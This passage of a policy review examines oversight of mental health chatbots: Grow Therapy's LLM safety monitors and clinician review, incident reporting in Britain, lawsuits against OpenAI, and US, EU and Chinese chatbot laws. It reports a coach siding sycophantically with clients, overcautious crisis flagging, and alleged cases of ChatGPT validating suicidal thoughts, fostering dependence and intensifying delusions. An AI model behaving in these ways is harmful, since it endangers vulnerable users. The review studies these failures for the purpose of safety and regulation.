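The most detailed public description of oversight in everyday use comes from Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with more than 25,000 clinicians and offers an AI coach to support people between therapy sessions. Scult and colleagues describe how the company supervised 352,649 conversations over about ten months, using a three-layer "human-on-the-loop" approach in which clinicians concentrate on the cases most likely to need them.

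The first is preventive design. Psychologists wrote instructions that limit the coach to reflection and practising skills, and forbid it from recommending medication, guiding trauma work or handling a crisis. Before release, the company ran simulated conversations, including one in which a client asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that they are taking more medication than prescribed. Therapists tried out the coach, and an outside security firm tried to make it break its rules.

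In the second layer, a separate LLM checks each message for danger while the coaching model writes its reply. If the concern is mild, the coach asks about safety and suggests resources. If it is serious, the system pauses the conversation, displays the 988 crisis line and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. Therapists can also read their clients' conversations and turn the coach off. A sudden pause may feel like the rejection some chatbot users have described in interviews, but here a clinician who knows the client finds out about it.

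The third layer is used to find patterns across conversations. Another LLM scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy and safety. Psychologists and social workers then read some of them, prioritizing safety events and sampling low-scoring and unusually long conversations more heavily. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations for comparison.

The reviewers confirmed poor quality about four times as often in conversations the software had flagged as in the rest. The software is therefore better than chance at picking out poor conversations, but the ratio does not show what share of them it finds. Suppose it flags 50 conversations in 1,000, and reviewers judge 10 of them (20%) to be poor. If 5% of the other 950 were also poor, the software would have missed about 48 and found one in six. If it flagged 200 conversations and the two rates stayed the same, it would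 find half of the poor ones. Scult and colleagues write that flagging captures a "substantial proportion" of the problems, but they do not publish the share of conversations flagged.

Their examples of what reviewers changed are more informative. Clinicians noticed that the safety system was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources, so the company adjusted its thresholds. They also found the coach siding with clients in disputes with other people, partly because the client's version of events built up in its memory over many turns. The company shortened the memory and sycophancy scores improved, although the report does not give the size of the improvement. This is some evidence from real use for the bounded memory that Balcombe and colleagues recommend.

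The company's software also detected more hopeful language by the end of 61.9% of conversations, and more motivation or readiness to act in 64.9%. Without a comparison group, these figures can't show that the coach helped. A coach that flattered its clients might also make them sound more hopeful.

All five authors declare ties to Grow Therapy. Three work for it, one advises it and one collaborates with it on research. The company has access to records that outsiders lack, which makes its report useful, but the report gives no counts of safety events, conversations read by clinicians or dangers the system missed. Readers therefore have to trust the company's statement that fewer false alarms did not mean more missed crises.

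The approach also depends on every user having a therapist. A client whose conversation the system has paused can open ChatGPT instead, perhaps without telling the therapist. Scult and colleagues say that in their experience clients appreciate the benefits of a supervised tool, but they give no figures.

### From a user to the regulator

Someone outside the company also needs to learn when a chatbot has harmed a person. Suppose a man in Britain uses a chatbot registered as a medical device for depression. Over several weeks, the chatbot encourages his belief that he no longer needs his medication. He stops taking the medication and ends up in hospital.

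The first difficulty is that the man may never blame the chatbot. The research firm Woodnewton interviewed 200 people for the MHRA, including adult users and potential users, teenagers, and professionals such as therapists and social workers. Users thought it would be very hard to recognise harm from a mental health app because so much else affects how they feel. If an app didn't work, they tended to decide it didn't suit them and delete it. They were much more likely to speak up if a professional had recommended the app, so the man's doctor may be the first to connect the chatbot with the harm, if the doctor knows about it.

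Patients, relatives and professionals can report suspected problems with medicines and medical devices to the MHRA through the Yellow Card scheme. None of the participants, including the professionals, thought of the scheme unprompted. In a separate 2024 survey, only 14% of the public said they knew even a little about it. Making a report brings the person no treatment or compensation, and Woodnewton compares it to giving blood. Participants wanted to report problems inside the app and to be asked occasionally whether it was causing any. The MHRA has since reworded the Yellow Card website to make clear that it accepts reports about digital mental health products.

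The manufacturer must also report. Rules in force in Great Britain since 16 June 2025 strengthen its obligation to monitor a device after sale and notify the regulator of serious incidents. MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025) describes a therapy chatbot that enables suicidal thoughts or delusions as one possible incident. Software usually causes harm indirectly, through what people do with its output, and AI Standards Hub's *Guidance for manufacturers on reporting adverse incidents* lists delayed or absent treatment as examples. The man's relapse could therefore count as an incident even though he decided to stop his medication.

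MHRA's *What happens after you report?* explains that a Yellow Card report is an early warning and won't always lead to an immediate change. The regulator looks for patterns across reports and can examine the manufacturer's plans to fix a problem. To investigate this case properly, an investigator would need the transcript, the model version, whatever the chatbot had stored about the man, and a record of any alert. One relapse might have happened anyway, so several similar relapses among users of the same version would be much stronger evidence of a fault.

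If the man had used ChatGPT, he probably could not have used this route. The MHRA invites Yellow Card reports about regulated technologies, and the manufacturer's duty to report applies only to medical devices. He could complain to OpenAI or leave a review in an app store. A data protection regulator might investigate a leak of his conversations, but a relapse is outside its remit. Harms from the chatbots that most people use for support are therefore the least likely to be reported to a health regulator.

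Cumulative harm is even harder to report, because someone who slowly comes to depend on a chatbot may have no single incident to describe. Researchers often leave out harms too. The MHRA cites a study which found that only 26% of trials of digital mental health products reported adverse events in their main results paper.

### When the model changes

The results of a safety test apply only to the version tested. Suppose a company stages 3,000 conversations with its chatbot and finds no dangerous reply. By the rule of three, the true rate of conversations with a dangerous reply under those conditions is probably below 0.1%. If the supplier of the underlying LLM then replaces the model, that limit no longer applies, even if the company hasn't changed its own instructions. The new model may be safer overall and still fail in a situation the old one handled well.

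The company should therefore repeat the whole test after an update, including every scenario that earlier versions failed. Smaller changes matter too, as Grow Therapy's adjustment to its coach's memory shows. Grow Therapy first tests each new set of instructions in simulated conversations, then tries it with some real clients and compares its results with the current version's. Releasing a change to a small group of clients first, and having clinicians read more of their conversations, would limit how many clients are exposed to a new fault.

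A British commission has proposed something similar for medical devices. Of the 761 respondents to its call for evidence, 73% thought the current rules insufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). In its final report of 10 September 2026, the commission recommended that new AI models start under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation as they prove safe. It also wants devices monitored throughout their working lives because AI can change after approval, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). Manufacturers would have a process for reporting a decline in performance, and the regulator could gain powers such as financial penalties, according to HTN.

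The government has not yet formally responded. The proposals concern AI-enabled medical devices, so an update to a general-purpose chatbot would not trigger them. For mental health products, the MHRA (2026) plans a regulatory sandbox, where companies work with the regulator to test ways of managing AI risks.

Updates also make past incidents harder to investigate. If a company has deleted the version involved, nobody can rerun the conversation to see whether the failure was a one-off or a regular fault. Keeping old versions and their settings for several years would solve this, but the company would have to store them and keep them secure.

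### Who may be answerable

A chatbot cannot be liable in England and Wales because, as Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* notes, AI has no legal personality there. A claim must be against a person or an organisation. For a product like Grow Therapy's coach, the obvious candidates are the developer that trained the underlying model, the company that deployed it, wrote its instructions and set the alarm thresholds, and the therapist who receives the alerts. A therapist might have to answer for ignoring an alert, but it would be unfair to blame them for one the system never sent.

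The best-known lawsuits mostly concern people who used ChatGPT on their own, with OpenAI as both developer and deployer and no clinician involved, so they do not test this division of responsibility. In an October 2026 case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy argue that ChatGPT in effect took the clinician's place. They allege that it practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

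The parents of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, according to their lawyers at Edelson (2026). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that they also argue OpenAI could have stopped the conversations or flagged them for human review, since it already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

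Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, concerning six adults and a 17-year-old. Four of the seven had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released the model GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had killed her and then himself. Fortune (2025) reports that the estate alleges ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and directed them at his mother. According to Hoodline (2025), OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was working to improve ChatGPT's recognition of distress. Soelberg's estate has brought a separate federal suit, which a judge refused to dismiss or pause in April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death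 suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling did not decide who was to blame.

A more recent case concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised death, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the case was one of 33 coordinated before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. The group began with 12 cases in February, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that in July the plaintiffs'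 lawyers expected 50 or more cases, in litigation that could last for years.

A central question in these cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, the families would have to show that ChatGPT was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that OpenAI was careless. They argue that design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy before safety, are defects. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from product liability law. The families could still claim negligence, but would then have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. Under either theory, they must also show that the chatbot contributed to the death, which is difficult when the person was already unwell.

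Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. The eight mainly accuse the company of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). That accusation may be easier to prove than the cause of a particular suicide, because it depends on what the company knew and what it told the public.

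For general-purpose chatbots, lawsuits partly make up for the lack of incident reporting because they make conversations and internal decisions public. But they cover only the most serious harms, and only when a family discovers the conversations and finds a lawyer. Mathias Habib's family waited three months for information while the Lebanese authorities examined his devices.

The suits also put conflicting pressures on companies that review conversations. In a case over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is harder to make in the Tumbler Ridge cases if OpenAI had already flagged the account. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users have filed a proposed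 class action alleging that outside contractors read millions of private chats without consent. Reviewing more conversations may therefore prevent more harm, but it also gives plaintiffs more evidence of what the company knew and more grounds for privacy complaints.

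## Which proposals have become law

The lawsuits against OpenAI rely on general rules about defective products, negligence and misleading claims, but American states have begun to pass laws specifically for chatbots. Shankar and colleagues cite a count of 143 state bills on AI and mental health by May 2025, 20 of which had become law in 11 states. In 2026 legislators introduced nearly 100 bills specifically about chatbots, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

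Some states restrict AI therapy. A larger group requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and refer suicidal users to crisis services.

### Bans on AI therapy

Illinois was one of the first states to act. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since 1 August 2025, bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. It defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health. The state's licensing department can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing.

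That definition could cover almost any supportive chatbot, but the act exempts public self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot could claim this exemption, but the claim might fail because the act does not mention such products and a chatbot, unlike a workbook, responds to its user.

Under the act, licensed professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, detect "emotions or mental states", or communicate therapeutically with clients, which includes offering empathy to someone in distress. Before using AI on a recorded or transcribed session, they must explain its purpose in writing and get the client's explicit consent, which cannot be given by accepting general terms of use.

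An Illinois therapist therefore probably could not give clients an AI coach like Grow Therapy's, or use a chatbot that speaks as a patient's inner critic, as in the SAFE-AI trial. Read literally, the rule on mental states could also stop a therapist from using software that flags a client as suicidal. The same client can still use ChatGPT unsupervised at home. Several frameworks treat a clinician's involvement as a safeguard, but in Illinois it can make using a chatbot unlawful.

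The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) mainly restricts companies' claims and products. Since 1 July 2025, a company may not state or imply that its AI is a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor, or that it can provide professional mental health care. It also may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to provide a service that would count as professional care if a person provided it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $15,000.

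ChatGPT seems to fall outside the programming rule because it has many uses, although OpenAI would break the rule on claims if it advertised ChatGPT as a counsellor. The act does not define "specifically programmed", so a company that instructs a general-purpose model to be a warm source of emotional support can't be sure whether it has broken the programming rule.

Nevada clinicians may use AI only for administrative work, and they must check the accuracy of any session notes it produces. Public schools may not use it to do the mental health work of a counsellor, psychologist or social worker. The state must also publish advice on finding professional care and free or low-cost crisis help, and on good practice for people who turn to AI when they are struggling. The American Psychological Association had called for public education of this kind.

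More states followed in 2026. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) adds Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont to Illinois and Nevada. Other counts differ, partly because the laws differ in scope. Tennessee's law forbids only advertising or representing an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, with a penalty of $5,000 per violation, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026). A company could comply by changing its marketing without changing the chatbot.

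Two of the newer laws fill gaps in the Illinois model. Maine requires clinicians who use AI to tell clients how they will store session data, whether it will be used to train a model, and when they will delete it, according to AI Law Wiki. Vermont exempts services that are part of research approved by a review board, DHInsights reports. The Illinois act has no research exception, so a team could have difficulty repeating the Therabot trial there.

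California's legislature passed a similar bill, SB 903. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice* (Ibarra, 2026) reports that the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, wanted AI to support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy. For example, software could have scored a mental health questionnaire, but a licensed professional would have had to interpret the result.

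### Utah's rules for permitted chatbots

Utah allows mental health chatbots and regulates how they treat users. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) has applied since 7 May 2025. It covers generative chatbots that hold conversations like those with a therapist, if the supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that they can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition. A supplier that avoids medical claims might escape medical device rules but can still fall under this law. Purely scripted products, such as guided meditations, are exempt.

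The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before first use, after seven days without use, and whenever the user asks. With narrow exceptions, the supplier may not sell users' messages or identifiable health information, or share them with third parties. One exception lets it share health information with a contractor the chatbot needs to function, but both companies must follow the federal health privacy rules that bind hospitals and their contractors. The supplier also may not use messages to choose advertisements, so a user who mentions trouble sleeping should not see an advert for sleeping aids as a result.

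These are the strongest privacy duties in any of the state laws discussed here, but they do not limit how long the supplier keeps conversations or stop it from training its own model on them. Fines are up to $2,500 per violation.

Utah encourages wider safety work by offering chatbot suppliers a legal defence. According to Counsel Stack's *Mental health chatbots*, the defence applies in certain cases under the state's professional licensing law if the supplier documents how it developed the chatbot and maintains and follows a policy that meets set requirements. A company that expects never to face such a case has less reason to write such a policy.

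### Crisis protocols and reminders for companion chatbots

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website and disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled.

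SB 243 defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities, covering AI that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. Its exemptions include bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. Many people use ChatGPT for more than that, and it can remember earlier conversations, so the law may well apply to it. If so, the law would cover the products most people use for support, which the therapy bans largely don't cover.

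The law sets no minimum standard for detecting risk. A company could have a protocol and publish it even if its software recognised only explicit statements and missed "everyone will be fine without me". People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Someone whose warning signs the software missed would first have to show that the company had broken the law.

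If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must disclose that it is AI and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. A 15-year-old who chats for two and a half hours every night would never see that reminder.

New York also passed a companion law in 2025. By September 2026, twelve states had such laws, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require disclosure and a crisis protocol, but the details vary:

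- New York requires reminders every three hours for users of all ages, while Connecticut and Washington require them hourly for minors, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).
- Washington's law forbids chatbots to claim to be human to any user. Several other states have that rule only for minors.
- Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", apart from exempt uses. Most other states require human-like features and a continuing relationship.
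- Oregon requires further intervention, based on clinical best practice, when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources.

Oregon's rule addresses the situation Nepal and colleagues tested, in which a user declines every referral. It requires further intervention but doesn't specify what kind, so companies will have to draw on research that has barely begun. Oregon also lets people sue for $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

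### Audits and stricter rules for minors

Many frameworks include independent audits, but these were slower to enter the law. A California Assembly analysis from July 2025 describes a version of SB 243 that would have required regular third-party audits with a public summary, but the final law requires neither. In September 2026 California brought audits back with SB 1119, but only for child safety. Operators of companion chatbots need independent audits, and a child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Companies must also assess the risks to children each year and publish the assessments, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026).

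New York went further in restricting chatbot behaviour. A law signed on 28 October 2026 bans 12 categories of unsafe features for under-18s from 1 January 2027. These include pretending to be human, building emotional dependence and encouraging self-harm. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for a violation, and the public can file complaints on a new state website. A court case could also force the company to shut down the chatbot and destroy data, according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

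To apply these rules, companies must find out which users are under 18. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that New York requires companies to use several methods, at least one of which does not need a government identity document, and to delete the age data afterwards. These requirements limit the privacy risk of age checks but can't prevent mistakes. A 13-year-old misclassified as an adult would lose the protection against chatbots that encourage dependence. Some states avoid this problem by applying certain restrictions to all users.

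Connecticut's law may be the hardest to satisfy. It forbids a company to offer minors a companion chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is "capable of" certain harmful interactions. These include offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions. Users can get almost any LLM to give advice on panic attacks, so a cautious company might exclude minors altogether.

### Federal attempts to override state law

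Federal law can override state law, a process called pre-emption. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, and technology companies generally prefer one national rule to many local ones. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move towards pre-emption since December 2025. It argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

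Congress has more power to do so. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the affected laws as those on AI development. If that is right, a state rule about how companies build models would be more likely to be pre-empted than one about referring a suicidal user to a crisis line. Bans on AI therapy may also be easier to defend, because they largely rely on states' established power to license health professionals, as Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) points out.

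Another federal proposal, the Safeguarding Adolescents from Exploitative Bots Act, would hold companies to a national standard that includes disclosure, breaks after three hours of uninterrupted use, and mental health safeguards, according to IAPP. A House committee has approved it as part of a larger package. Moen found no federal statute on AI therapy or companion chatbots as of 25 October 2026, so companies still had to follow each state's rules.

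### The European Union and China

The European Union's AI Act has no special rules for mental health chatbots, but three parts of it are relevant to them. One is Article 5, which since February 2025 has banned AI that manipulates or deceives people, or exploits vulnerabilities such as age or disability, in ways that distort their behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A companion chatbot that pleads with a lonely user to stay might break this rule, but a regulator would need evidence of significant harm, and researchers have struggled to provide that evidence.

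Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to ensure that users are told they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. The Act does not require a crisis protocol or break reminders.

The Act's stricter rules, such as those on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body, as most mental health software devices do under EU law. The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date for these devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to August 2028. A general-purpose chatbot sold without medical claims would not become high-risk by this route. Half the countries in WHO's European region have already introduced AI chatbots for patients, according to Stanciuc.

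In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed more direct intervention in draft rules on human-like AI. A person would have to take over the conversation when a user explicitly mentioned suicide. Based on OpenAI's 2025 figures, a product of ChatGPT's size might need around a million such takeovers a week. Users would also get a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and minors would need a guardian's consent for emotional companionship services.

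### What the laws require and what they omit

The table compares the main laws with the frameworks' requirements. A dash means that the requirement is not among a law's main duties.

| Requirement | Illinois | Nevada | Utah | California | New York | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Only licensed people may provide therapy | No claims to be a therapist; no system programmed for care | — | — | — | No harmful manipulation |
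| Disclosure | When clinicians use AI on recorded sessions | — | Before use, after seven days away, on request | If users might be misled; always for known minors | Repeated every three hours | Required unless obvious |
| Privacy | Therapists' records are confidential | Clinicians must follow existing privacy law | No sale of messages or advertising based on them | — | Companies must delete age-check data | Left to the GDPR |
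| Crisis protocol | — | — | — | Required and published | Required | — |
| Testing | — | — | — | Child safety audits | — | For high-risk devices |
| Reporting | — | — | — | Annual figures on crisis referrals from July 2027 | Public complaints website | Serious incidents, for high-risk systems |
| Minors | — | Schools may not replace counsellors with AI | — | Break reminders, limits on sexual content, audits | 12 banned features and age checks from 2027 | No exploiting of age |

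Legislators have mostly adopted requirements that are easy to check. The most common duty in the table is disclosure, and anyone can see whether a chatbot displays an AI label. In experiments, however, a plain AI label did little to reduce a chatbot's influence.

Some of the frameworks' most important proposals are missing from the 2025 laws in Illinois, Nevada, Utah and California. None of these laws requires a company to test its chatbot on simulated adults in crisis before release, show that it improves users' health, or watch for dependence over many sessions. None requires a company to find out whether a user reached human help, report individual injuries to a health regulator, or involve people with lived experience in the design. Tobey and colleagues identify four common themes in the companion laws, and these duties are not among them.

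The gap is partly due to limits in the evidence. A legislature can't sensibly set a limit for emotional dependence when researchers have no agreed way to measure it. But several test suites already exist for crisis testing, so a state could require companies to run one and publish the results without setting a pass mark.

### Whether bans protect people

Supporters of a ban argue that software, unlike a therapist, doesn't answer to a licensing board. In *AI regulation in Nevada*, the Nevada chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, which campaigned for the state's law, objects to platforms that claim to offer "therapy" without credentials, oversight or accountability. Its members have a professional interest in keeping the work for licensed people, but the poor results of Character.AI's "Therapist" in MIRROR-Eval support the complaint.

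Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues against the law, saying it could deny residents a new form of safe and effective treatment. So far, trials only modestly support the claim that the treatment is effective, and offer much less support for the claim that it is safe. But a broad ban also makes it harder to develop a supervised product and test both claims.

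Another objection is that people who lose a purpose-built chatbot will turn to a general-purpose one. The shift might be small, because most people who use chatbots for support already choose ChatGPT. For the same reason, a ban that leaves ChatGPT available protects few people. The ChatMind trial also suggests that those who switched might not be worse off. Researchers could estimate how many people switch by comparing which chatbots people use in Illinois and in a similar state without a ban.

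The evidence supports a ban on false claims more than a ban on supervised use. A rule against posing as a therapist protects people from a specific deception and places little burden on honest companies, while stopping therapists from offering monitored chatbots removes a safeguard.

It is too early to judge how well companies comply, since most of the companion laws have not taken effect and California's first annual reports are not due until after July 2027. In one discouraging early sign, the companion apps tested in MIRROR-Eval rarely covered crisis referral with users who had suicidal thoughts but no plan, even though SB 243 was already in force. MIRROR-Eval did not check legal compliance, and the apps may behave differently for users in California, but the state has good reason to run the same test there.

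States have also used older laws. The eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 relied on consumer protection law. Pennsylvania sued over Character.AI characters that posed as psychiatrists, alleging the unlicensed practice of medicine (Ruttenberg, 2026, *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License*). Pennsylvania is not on Ruder's list of states with AI therapy bans. If its case succeeds, other states may not need a new law to act against chatbots that pose as clinicians.
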